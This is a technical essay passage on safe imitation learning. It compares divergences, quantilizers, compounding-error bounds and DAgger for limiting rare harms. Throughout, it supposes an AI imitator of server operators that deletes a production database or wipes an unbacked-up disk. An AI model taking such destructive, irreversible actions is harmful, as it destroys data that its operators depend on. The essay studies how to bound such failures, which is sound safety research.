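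Other methods don't use the classifier. In *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2021) estimate how often the demonstrator visits each pair, then use that estimate as a fixed reward and add a bonus for variety. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) uses a learned model to convert the imitator's and demonstrator's states into points in a common space, then measures how close the imitator's points are to their nearest neighbours among the demonstrator's.

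A third group of methods avoids practice in the environment. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes DemoDICE, which treats the occupancy measure as the unknown and solves for it under the same balance condition that Kosoy uses. It keeps the solution close to both the expert recordings and a set of imperfect ones. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (2020) fits a model of the states in the recordings and uses samples from it in place of the states the imitator would really reach. According to the paper, nothing can fully make up for the lack of practice when there is only a fixed dataset. These methods would avoid practising on the live servers, but they can't observe which states the policy actually reaches.

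Some methods compare only states, which helps when the recordings don't include the demonstrator's actions. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *f-IRL* that a designer can also specify the desired state distribution by hand and give unsafe states zero probability. That protects only against the unsafe states the designer thought of. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, warns that matching state occupancy does not in general ensure expert-like behaviour. For example, an operator who emails a customer list to a stranger may leave the servers in the same state as one who doesn't.

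Language models have their own version of the loop. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a classifier on eight numbers per response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. The demonstrations in their main experiment came from GPT-5.1, not from humans. After ordinary training on 4,000 demonstrations, a small model beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training against the classifier raised this to 85.8%. But the classifier can only detect differences in the averages of those eight numbers, their squares and their products. If the features for a server session were disk space freed and requests closed, deleting a database would look the same as deleting a large volume of old logs.

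### The operator who always takes the shortcut

Even a perfect match of state-action occupancy can miss how actions are distributed across episodes. Suppose some commands ask for confirmation, and operators can skip the prompt with a shortcut that changes nothing in the state description. Each episode has one operator and 100 steps. In one company, one operator in a hundred always takes the shortcut and the others never do. In another, every operator takes it with 1% probability, independently at each step.

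| | One operator in 100 always takes it | Every operator takes it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a shortcut | 1% | 1% |
| Episodes with at least one | 1% | 63% |
| Episodes with at least ten | 1% | 0.000008% |

The occupancy measures are identical, so any harm that adds up over steps has the same expected value in both companies. But if a single shortcut is enough to spoil a session's audit record, the second company spoils 63 times as many records. If damage requires ten shortcuts in one session, the second company is far safer.

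An imitator trained on the first company's records can match their occupancy perfectly and still behave like the second company. A quantilizer that kept the top tenth of the first company's sessions could raise the share of sessions with a shortcut to at most 10%, while this imitator raises it to 63%.

There is a limit to how bad this can get. Let $N$ be the number of times that some harmful pair occurs in an episode. If the imitator matches the operators' occupancy, counted without discounting, then

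$$P_\pi(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]=\mathbb{E}_H[N]=P_H(N\ge 1)\;\mathbb{E}_H[N\mid N\ge 1].$$

The chance that a harm occurs at least once in an episode can't exceed the average number of times it occurs per episode, and the match fixes that average. The chance of the harm can therefore grow by at most a factor equal to the average number of times it occurs in the human episodes that contain it. For the shortcut, that factor is 100. Operators who delete the database do so once in an episode, so the factor is one, and a perfect match keeps the chance of deletion at or below one in a million.

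This bound needs an undiscounted count because discounting gives late events very little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, step 500 of a long session has a weight of about $7\times10^{-5}$, and that step and all later ones together have a weight of 0.7%. An imitator could delete the database at step 500 of *every* session, and the deletion itself would add less than $10^{-4}$ to the occupancy error. For finite tasks, the undiscounted measure in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* avoids this problem, although it misses shortcuts in the same way.

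### Operators with memories

The operator who always takes the shortcut behaves consistently for a whole session. A policy that receives only the current state can't do this, because the state doesn't indicate which operator to imitate. At best, it can average over the operators in each state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that this average reproduces the group's occupancy exactly when each operator is weighted by the time they spend in the state. This holds even if individuals remember earlier steps or a different person takes over each episode, but averaging changes the distribution of episodes.

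In their example, an agent repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. The memoryless version stops at random, so its episodes vary in length. On the servers, suppose operators start a backup, wait exactly ten steps for it to finish and then clear the disk. If the state description doesn't include the backup's progress, the memoryless imitator waits with probability 10/11 at each step and clears the disk with probability 1/11. Its average wait is ten steps, the same as the operators', but it clears the disk too early in 61% of episodes.

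Laroche and colleagues also show that the memoryless version can produce every episode that the original can. It may produce episodes that the original never would, too. Suppose half the operators back up disk A and then wipe it, and the other half do the same with disk B. If the state description records only that one backup has finished, the imitator will wipe the disk that wasn't backed up half the time. No operator does this, so the density ratio for those episodes is infinite, even though the recorded occupancies match exactly. If the state description also included which disk had a backup, the harm would be visible as a single state-action pair.

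Real demonstrators behave like this. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current observation did. In one task, people paused when the robot's hand reached a drawer handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. A memoryless policy could only guess when to end the pause. Memoryless policies completed 69% of the tasks, while policies that acted on observations a few steps old completed 94%.

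Memory explains only part of that gap. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much memory a task's demonstrations showed and how much performance a memoryless policy lost on it, and they attribute part of the gap to accumulating errors. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) directly compared demonstrators with and without memory and found that memory mattered more than accumulating errors in their setting. They think human experts inevitably depend on the past, and on preferences and information that the recordings leave out.

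The obvious remedy is to give the imitator a memory too. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy can reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of total reward, not just its average, if it receives a running total of the reward. Memoryless policies can fall well short of this even in a three-step task. In the shortcut example, a running count of shortcuts would be enough, because an imitator that had taken one at the first step could then keep taking them. But someone has to decide in advance what to count, which isn't possible for a harm no one has thought of.

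The general solution is to include the whole history in the state. Language models already do this, since their state is all the text so far. *SequenceMatch* (2023) uses the fact that equal occupancy then implies equal probabilities for every next word, which determine the distribution of whole texts. With complete histories, exactly matching any one of actions, states or whole episodes again means matching the other two, at least for everything the recordings contain.

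The difficulty is that almost every history is new. Lazzati and Metelli construct a task in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly how the environment works. With eleven states and ten steps, almost a billion recorded episodes would still leave an expected error of at least 0.18 in the probability of some set of total rewards. A guarantee with an additive error that large would be useless against a one-in-a-million harm.

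## Choosing the divergence: what each allows on rare states

A trained imitator never matches the operators exactly, and how much more often it could take a rare action depends on which divergence its developers use to measure the mismatch. Suppose again that operators delete the database in one episode in a million. A divergence of 0.01 would let an imitator delete it at 1.01 times that rate under the strictest of the seven divergences below, and at more than 28,000 times that rate under the loosest.

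### Seven measures of mismatch

Write $H(e)$ for the probability that the operators produce episode $e$, and $\pi(e)$ for the imitator's probability. With $m=\tfrac12(\pi+H)$ for an even mixture of the two, the seven measures are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total variation}&=\tfrac12\sum_e|\pi(e)-H(e)|\\
\text{Squared Hellinger distance}&=\sum_e\bigl(\sqrt{\pi(e)}-\sqrt{H(e)}\bigr)^2\\
\text{Forward KL}=\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,\pi)&=\sum_e H(e)\ln\frac{H(e)}{\pi(e)}\\
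\text{Reverse KL}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,H)&=\sum_e \pi(e)\ln\frac{\pi(e)}{H(e)}\\
\text{Jensen–Shannon}&=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,m)\\
\text{Chi-squared}&=\sum_e\frac{(\pi(e)-H(e))^2}{H(e)}\\
\text{Maximum log-ratio}&=\ln\max_e\frac{\pi(e)}{H(e)}
\end{aligned}$$

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it is the $\varepsilon$ of an additive bound. Both Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences average the logarithm of a probability ratio, but forward KL averages over what the operators do and reverse KL over what the imitator does. The maximum log-ratio is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is the quantity that a quantilizer limits.

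Most imitation methods minimise one of the averages. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) classifies the standard methods by the divergence they minimise. Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL between action probabilities in the states the demonstrator visited. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's classifier method, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a close relative of GAIL, minimises the reverse KL between those measures.

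Conventions differ by factors of two. Some authors halve the squared Hellinger distance, and Ke and colleagues leave out the halves in Jensen–Shannon.

### One event in a million

Let $p=10^{-6}$ be the operators' probability of deleting the database in an episode, and $x$ the imitator's. Sort all possible episodes into two groups, those with a deletion and those without. A lemma in Ke and colleagues implies that this merging can't increase any of the first six divergences. It can't increase the maximum log-ratio either, because the ratio for a group is an average of the ratios inside it. The divergence between the two-way splits $(x,1-x)$ and $(p,1-p)$ is therefore at most 0.01. An imitator can reach that limit by keeping the operators' proportions within each group and changing only the sizes of the groups. The largest possible $x$ is then the solution of one equation, which is simple once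 we drop the negligible terms:

- For total variation, $x-p=0.01$, so $x$ is just over 1%.
- For squared Hellinger, $(\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{p})^2\approx0.01$. Since $\sqrt p=0.001$, $\sqrt x$ is about 0.101 and $x$ about 1.02%.
- For forward KL, $-\ln(1-x)\approx0.01$, which gives about 1%. The deletions themselves hardly count, because operators almost never make them. The cost comes from the slightly lower probability of everything else.
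- For reverse KL, $x\ln(x/p)-x\approx0.01$. At $x=0.00157$, the logarithm is 7.36 and the left side is 0.0100.
- For Jensen–Shannon, $\tfrac12x\ln2+\tfrac18x^2\approx0.01$, so $x$ is about 2.9%.
- For chi-squared, $(x-p)^2/p\approx0.01$, so $x-p$ is $10^{-4}$.
- For the maximum log-ratio, $x=e^{0.01}p$.

The table gives the solutions of the full equations. The last column gives them for a harm that operators cause once in a billion episodes.

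| Divergence, set to 0.01 | Highest deletion rate allowed | Multiple of a one-in-a-million human rate | Multiple of a one-in-a-billion human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.86% | 28,600 | 28.6 million |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.02% | 10,200 | 9.98 million |
| Total variation | 1.00% | 10,001 | 10 million |
| Forward KL (human to imitator) | 0.996% | 9,960 | 9.95 million |
| Reverse KL (imitator to human) | 0.157% | 1,570 | 795,000 |
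| Chi-squared | 0.0101% | 101 | 3,160 |
| Maximum log-ratio | 0.000101% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Halving the squared Hellinger distance would raise its figure to 2.0%, and using Ke and colleagues' convention would lower the Jensen–Shannon figure to 1.4%, but neither change affects the pattern. For a company running 10,000 episodes a day, Jensen–Shannon allows 286 lost databases a day, reverse KL allows 16, chi-squared allows one, and the maximum log-ratio allows one every 99 days.

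Only the maximum log-ratio gives a bound like a quantilizer's, which limits every harm, however rare, to the same multiple of its human rate. Total variation, squared Hellinger, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon give additive bounds, because their ceiling on the harm's probability barely moves as the harm gets rarer. The reverse KL ceiling falls only logarithmically, dropping by about half when the harm becomes a thousand times rarer. The ceiling for chi-squared, which some methods use as a penalty alongside a proxy reward, falls faster, with the square root of the human rate. As a multiple of that rate, though, it still grows without limit as the harm gets rarer.

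These figures are for whole episodes. A total variation of 0.01 between occupancy measures could allow a deletion in every 100-step episode.

### A safe policy can be far from human

A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth limits deletions to at most ten in a million. To guarantee the same limit, total variation would have to be at most 0.000009, reverse KL at most 0.000014 and chi-squared at most 0.000081. The maximum log-ratio could be as large as 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

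That quantilizer far exceeds the other three limits. Its total variation from the operators is 0.9, because it discards nine tenths of what they do. Its reverse KL is 2.3 and its chi-squared divergence is 9. It looks like a poor imitation by all these averages, yet it never makes anything more than ten times as likely as the operators do. Another policy with the same reverse KL could delete the database in 20% of episodes, and one with the same chi-squared divergence could do so in 0.3%. A developer who ranked policies by average closeness to human behaviour would therefore prefer many unsafe policies to a quantilizer.

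### Between the average and the maximum

Reverse KL, chi-squared and the maximum log-ratio belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. The member of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,H)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_e\pi(e)^\alpha H(e)^{1-\alpha}.$$

According to *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018), the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the logarithm of one plus chi-squared at 2, and the maximum log-ratio at infinity. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, according to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), so a fixed limit is at least as strict at a higher order.

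*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a bound for any event $E$ at any order above 1:

$$P_\pi(E)\;\le\;\bigl(e^{D_\alpha(\pi\|H)}\,P_H(E)\bigr)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The proof in *Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) applies Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products, once. For each $e$ in the event, $\pi(e)$ equals $\pi(e)/H(e)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ times $H(e)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. The inequality bounds the sum of these products by one factor that depends on the divergence times another that depends on the human probability of the event.

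If the divergence of order 10 is 0.01, an event with probability $10^{-6}$ under the human distribution has probability at most about four in a million under the imitator. For a one-in-a-billion event, the bound is about eight times the human probability. This factor grows as events get rarer, so the bound is not strictly multiplicative, but the factor stays below ten for every harm in the table. The bound at order 2 is much weaker. It allows the one-in-a-million event a probability of 0.1%, ten times what the direct chi-squared calculation gives. A divergence of high finite order would be a reasonable substitute for the maximum if anyone could measure it. It is hard to measure because raising the density ratio to a high power makes the result depend on the few episodes with the largest ratios, which may never appear in the recordings.

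### Counting how far the probability moves

None of these divergences accounts for how different two outcomes are, so mistaking one old log for another counts as much as mistaking a log for the database. The Wasserstein distance does account for this, because it measures the smallest average distance probability must move to make the two distributions equal.

Lazzati and Metelli apply it to the distribution of total reward. If the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their averages differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and their averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes differ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. This second average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a common measure of tail risk in finance.

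If the imitator's and operators' distributions of cost per session are within $100 in Wasserstein-1 distance, the imitator costs on average at most $100 more per session. With a database worth $2 million, this allows at most 50 extra deletions per million sessions, far fewer than a total variation distance of 0.01 allows. Over the worst hundredth of sessions, the imitator's average cost may exceed the operators' by up to $10,000. Over the worst millionth, the limit is $100 million, which provides no protection because no session can lose that much.

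The protection also depends on knowing the reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the learner knows how the environment works, a manageable number of demonstrations is enough to match the demonstrators' distribution of total reward closely, even when the reward is unknown. However, they have no practical algorithm for that case. With a known reward, they tested their methods on 50 small random problems with five steps and a total reward between 0 and 5. After 10,000 demonstrations by demonstrators whose actions depended on earlier steps, behavioural cloning's distribution was 0.068 away from theirs on average. A version that also kept track of the reward so far was 0.005 away. Even the smaller error would leave the average total reward in the worst thousandth of cases uncertain by 5, the whole possible range.

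Comparing states and actions requires choosing a distance between them. For example, GitLab's engineer ran the right command on the wrong server, and any distance based on the text of the command would put the correct action and the disastrous one close together. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove a related limit in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Even when costs change smoothly with the chosen distance, occupancy measures within $\delta$ of each other can have CVaRs that differ by $\delta/\alpha$.

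### Habits and the gaps between them

The table shows the most harm each divergence allows. The choice of divergence also affects which mistakes an imitator tends to make when it cannot reproduce everything the demonstrator does.

Ke and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who steer left or right around a tree, each half of the time. The imitator draws its steering angle from a single bell curve of fixed width, so it can't have two peaks. Forward KL becomes very large when the imitator gives almost no probability to something that people do. The best fit therefore covers both sides, with its peak in the middle, and the car often hits the tree. Reverse KL becomes very large when the imitator does something that people hardly ever do, but it is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when the imitator ignores half of their behaviour. The best fit under reverse KL therefore passes the tree on the same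 side every time. Statisticians call a peak a mode, so forward KL is *mode-covering* and reverse KL is *mode-seeking*.

Forward KL can even favour a policy that mostly takes an action the demonstrator never takes. In another of their examples, the demonstrator chooses action $a$ or $b$ with equal probability and never $c$. The imitator must either always choose $a$, always choose $b$, or follow a mixed policy that mostly chooses $c$. If the mixed policy chooses $a$ and $b$ 1% of the time each, its forward KL is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Always choosing $a$ has an infinite forward KL, because it never chooses $b$. Forward KL therefore favours the mixed policy, which chooses $c$ 98% of the time. Jensen–Shannon falls between the two KL directions and may behave like either, depending on the task and on where training starts.

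The problem arises when the imitator is too simple for the behaviour. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gets the same result with a bell curve of adjustable width and likewise attributes it to a model less expressive than its target. A network that gives each terminal command its own probability can represent two habits at once, so the server administrator is less likely to blend them into one bad action, as happens in the example of driving into the tree. But it can still mix habits across steps, as the memoryless imitator does when it backs up one disk and wipes the other.

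Mode-seeking has its own danger, because some of the rare things people do are precautions. Suppose an emergency arises in one drive in 10,000, and drivers brake hard in 99% of emergencies. An imitator that never brakes hard has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL is only about 0.0005 because emergencies are so rare.

Forward KL is infinite if the imitator never brakes in an emergency, but it can be small if the imitator brakes very rarely. If the imitator brakes in 1% of emergencies, forward and reverse KL are both about 0.00045, well inside the limit of 0.01 used above, yet the imitator fails to brake 99 times as often as humans do. Similarly, if operators take a manual database snapshot in one of every thousand sessions, a forward KL of 0.01 allows an imitator to take one in every 60 million. The maximum log-ratio would detect the failure to brake, because the ratio for driving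 on is 99 however rare emergencies are.

### Does the direction of KL matter in practice?

Ke and colleagues argued that reverse KL is safer because an imitator that sticks to one human habit at least fails in a familiar way. Their evidence comes mostly from very small problems. On a three-by-three grid where the demonstrator went round an undesirable centre square, the best policy under reverse KL kept to one of the demonstrator's routes, while the best policies under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon mixed the routes unsafely. Ke and colleagues also trained imitators on six simulated control tasks. Reverse KL reached higher rewards than GAIL on three and did about as well on the other three. But the demonstrators were trained networks with a single habit, and both methods needed some of the true reward mixed in before they learned reliably, so the control tasks provide little evidence about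 imitating people with several habits.

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two KL directions more directly by building FAIRL, a forward-KL version of AIRL that changes only the reward. The table gives each method's reward for a state-action pair, calculated from the researchers' formulas, which assume a perfect classifier.

| Imitator's rate for a pair, relative to the demonstrator's | AIRL (reverse KL) | GAIL (Jensen–Shannon) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
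|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.30 | −0.10 | −23.0 |
| Equal | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10 times | −2.30 | −2.40 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 times | −9.21 | −9.21 | 0.0009 |

FAIRL heavily penalizes a policy for neglecting something the demonstrator does, but barely penalizes it for doing something ten thousand times as often as the demonstrator does. AIRL's reward keeps falling as the excess grows. So does GAIL's in this version, which rewards the policy for pairs that the classifier labels as human. The reward in Ho and Ermon's original formula levels off near zero instead. These differences matter only if the classifier has learned the ratio correctly, which is hard for a pair that never appears in the recordings.

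On four simulated walking and running tasks, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference to average performance. With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a running task, behavioural cloning scored −62, AIRL (reverse KL) 8,043 and FAIRL (forward KL) 7,924. With 32 demonstrations, the scores were 872, 8,347 and 8,302. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that AIRL beats cloning because it matches the states the demonstrator visits, not because it uses reverse KL. They leave open whether mode-seeking helps, since a fair test would need demonstrators with several habits.

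Later comparisons of the two directions come largely from training generative models with rewards, and their results conflict. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that standard reinforcement learning for reasoning models implicitly minimises a reverse KL to a reward-based target, and attributes models' tendency to keep producing one kind of solution to this. It proposes using an approximation of forward KL instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that reverse KL worked better for a small model learning mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output more varied than was useful. Both papers measure task success, so neither settles which direction is safer.

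*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, shows that forward KL limits how much any outcome's probability can differ from its target. The maximum difference is the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of about 7 percentage points. This bound is tight enough to preserve variety among common outputs, but it would allow a precaution that people take in 5% of cases to almost disappear.

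### Measuring the worst episodes

Average scores can hide rare bad episodes, so some researchers have measured the worst episodes directly. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL imitators on five simulated control tasks and compared their worst episodes with those of the demonstrators, which were again trained networks. The table shows the CVaR, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. Lower is better, and a negative cost is a reward. The paper's own method, RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning), adds a penalty on the CVaR of a cost that the classifier supplies.

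| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL had a worse tail than the demonstrator on four tasks and a better one on Walker. RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks, and a better one than the demonstrator on three. But each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only five episodes. On Humanoid, GAIL was much worse than the demonstrator even at the boundary of the worst tenth (−2,641 against −9,840, where lower is better), so failure was common there.

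Lacotte and colleagues could not reproduce GAIL's poor tails, although they used the same implementation. This didn't surprise them, because the policy is the only source of randomness in the original tasks. They also report an error in a gradient formula in the RAIL paper, which they corrected before testing RAIL. They then added noise to four tasks and measured the worst 30% of episodes. Their own method requires the imitator's CVaR to be no worse than the demonstrator's, whereas RAIL does not use the demonstrator's tail.

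| Task | Average cost: demonstrator, GAIL | Worst 30%: demonstrator | Worst 30%: GAIL | Worst 30%: RAIL | Worst 30%: Lacotte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −333, −296 | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
| Pendulum | 162, 907 | 401 | 1,495 | 1,527 | 1,419 |
| Hopper | −6,096, −5,428 | −5,590 | −4,913 | −5,141 | −5,202 |
| Walker | −7,651, −6,542 | −6,440 | −5,341 | −6,012 | −6,111 |

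CartPole, a pole-balancing task, is the clearest case of average reward hiding poor results in the tail, meaning the worst episodes. GAIL's reward was 11% below the demonstrator's on average but 63% below it in the tail. On Hopper and Walker, the tail was only slightly worse than the average would suggest, and on Pendulum every imitator did badly on both measures. The new method had the best tail results on all four tasks, though its confidence interval overlaps RAIL's on every task except CartPole.

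These experiments suggest that matching occupancy can produce an imitator whose bad episodes are worse than its demonstrator's, and that training on the tail can help. But the failures in them occurred in a tenth or a third of episodes. If an imitator deleted the database in 1% of episodes, a 50-episode test would miss it about 60% of the time. Even for the more common failures in these experiments, Lacotte and colleagues needed 100 demonstrations, while many earlier GAIL tests used at most 20, because only the bad episodes carry information about the tail.

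*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also deals with changed conditions, where an imitator may break safety limits that the demonstrator kept under normal conditions. It adds a CVaR constraint for each step and penalises the policy for violating it, so the policy departs from the demonstrator only as far as safety requires. Engineers must write the safety limits as inequalities on the system's state. This suits a robot that has to stay clear of a wall, but it does not protect against harms that no one has listed.

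### Why not train on the largest ratio?

If the maximum log-ratio gives the right kind of bound, we could try to minimise it directly. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) rewrites it, for finite sets of outcomes, as a search over test functions, similar to the one that GAIL's classifier performs. The mathematics therefore doesn't rule out direct minimisation, but the data make it difficult.

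Ordinary training uses averages, which a random batch of recordings estimates fairly well. The maximum may depend on a single kind of episode, and a batch that contains no such episode is useless for estimating it. Suppose the developers have 100,000 recorded episodes, none with a deletion. The operators' true deletion rate could be one in a million or one in a billion, and the recordings can hardly distinguish the two. If an imitator deletes the database once in a million episodes, the ratio of its rate to the operators' is one in the first case and a thousand in the second.

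A neural network usually gives some positive probability even to commands that no operator would ever type, which makes the maximum log-ratio infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects reverse KL as an objective for a similar reason when the target excludes some outputs, while forward KL remains finite. Ke and colleagues mention that adding noise to both distributions could fix this by removing exact zeros. But the noise would also give positive probability to operators typing commands they never type, so a bound on the noisy ratio would not carry over to the real one.

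Estimating the ratio after training is no easier. Classifier methods give a lower bound on the divergence, so they err by understating it. Ke and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, a finite sample can't give a useful upper bound on reverse KL either, because it can't include everything the demonstrator might do.

The strongest result of this kind comes from differential privacy, a field that faces the same estimation problem. A program is differentially private if changing one person's record makes no output more than a fixed factor more likely. This is a limit on a density ratio, and users may want to check it by running the program. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) prove that no general method can estimate the factor from samples. Whatever accuracy and confidence are requested, any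 method that eventually stops fails on some distributions, even if it can draw as many samples as it likes and decide as it goes when to stop. The largest ratio can always belong to an outcome too rare for the method to have seen.

They also prove that estimation is possible when probability densities change slowly enough across a closed interval. The estimate comes from dividing the interval into bins, counting the samples from each distribution in every bin, and taking the largest ratio. This condition is strong. On an interval of length one, if neither density can change by more than one unit from end to end, both must lie between 0.5 and 1.5 everywhere, so their ratio can't exceed three, whatever the samples are. Such an interval has no rare regions, so it can't represent a case like the one-in-a-million deletion.

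## Learning from finitely many demonstrations: what compounding-error results show

No general method can estimate the largest density ratio from samples, but developers can easily measure how often an imitator picks the same command as the operators in recorded situations. If it picks a different command once in 10,000 steps, it departs from the operators in about 1% of 100-step sessions. The outcome of those sessions then depends on how it behaves in states that the recordings may not contain.

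For example, the imitator might fail to clear some old logs. The disk is then fuller than operators ever let it get, so the imitator has to extrapolate from recordings of emptier disks. This makes another mistake more likely, and that mistake can lead to an even less familiar state. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and much of the theory of imitation learning concerns how fast it grows with the length of an episode. The theorems mostly bound average reward, so they must be adapted before they apply to a one-in-a-million harm.

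### Why the bound grows with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell proved the best-known result in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose operators always choose the same command in the same state. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the imitator would choose a different command, averaged over the $T$ steps of the operators' sessions, then the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the operators' by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

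To see why, imagine running the imitator and an operator side by side on identical servers, with the same luck. Until they first disagree, both are in the same state, and it is a state from an operator's session. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of a disagreement at step $t$ of such a session, the first disagreement comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. At worst, every step from then on costs 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

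$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

The imitator can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and the effects can last for up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and $T=100$, the bound is one bad step per episode. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.01 bad steps per episode.

Actual errors can come close to this limit. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. If the program makes one error per 10,000 predictions when its input is correct, it makes an average of 0.50 errors in total when it runs on its own output for 100 steps, because one wrong value tends to make the following values wrong too.

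Deletions need a different calculation, since a session can lose the database only once. In the side-by-side comparison, an event can become more likely only through sessions in which the imitator and the operator have disagreed. So for any event $E$,

$$P_\pi(E)\;\le\;P_H(E)+T\varepsilon.$$

This bound has only one factor of $T$, but it is additive. Under it, our imitator could still delete the database in just over 1% of sessions, 10,000 times the human rate. Guaranteeing at most ten deletions per million sessions would require $\varepsilon \le 9\times10^{-8}$, or about one different command in eleven million.

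Compounding affects how much of that 1% turns into harm. If operators reach a state in one session out of a million, an imitator that always deleted the database there would add at most one deletion per million sessions, as long as it reached the state no more often than they do. But ordinary mistakes earlier in the session can make the imitator reach such states often. If half of its departures lead to a nearly full disk, and it responds by deleting the largest thing on the disk, the deletion rate is 0.5%. A test on recorded sessions would miss this because $\varepsilon$ covers only the states that operators visit.

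### Asking the operators about the imitator's states

An obvious remedy is to collect training data in the states that the imitator reaches. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. Record operators at work and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Run the imitator and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask an operator which command they would give in each of those states.
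4. Add the answers to the data and train a new imitator on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from the second step, and finally keep the imitator that does best in validation.

In early rounds, an operator can take over for some steps so that a poor imitator doesn't spend its time in states that a better one would never reach.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ is now measured on the states the imitator itself reaches. A session in which the imitator hands over to an operator after nine steps differs from one in which it hands over after ten in who chooses the tenth command. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if an operator takes over immediately afterwards. Delaying the handover by one step then adds at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at that step. Delaying it from the start of the session to the end adds at most $uT\varepsilon$.

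If an operator can undo any mistake in five bad steps, $u$ is 5, and the bound in our example falls from one bad step per session to 0.05. The full theorem for DAgger requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and it adds a constant to the bound. The constant makes little difference when comparing long episodes with short ones, but it is far too large an error for an event with a probability of one in a million.

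An imitator can recover from a nearly full disk but not from losing a database that has no backup. For an unrecoverable mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger therefore helps least with the kind of harm that a quantilizer is meant to limit. It can still help indirectly by teaching the imitator to deal with a nearly full disk before anything worse happens. But like training against a classifier, it would need disposable copies of the servers.

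Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game, where a human gave the demonstrations, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program did. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. When a run fails in games like these, the only consequence is a restart.

On-policy distillation is a modern relative of DAgger for language models. A student model writes a text, and a teacher model, usually a larger one, supplies probabilities for each next word given what the student has written so far. The student can thus learn how to continue after its own mistakes, which would seldom appear in texts written by the teacher. A teacher model can give this feedback millions of times, far more often than a human operator could. But because the student imitates a model, it may also copy any way in which the teacher differs from people.

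### Limits that more questions cannot remove

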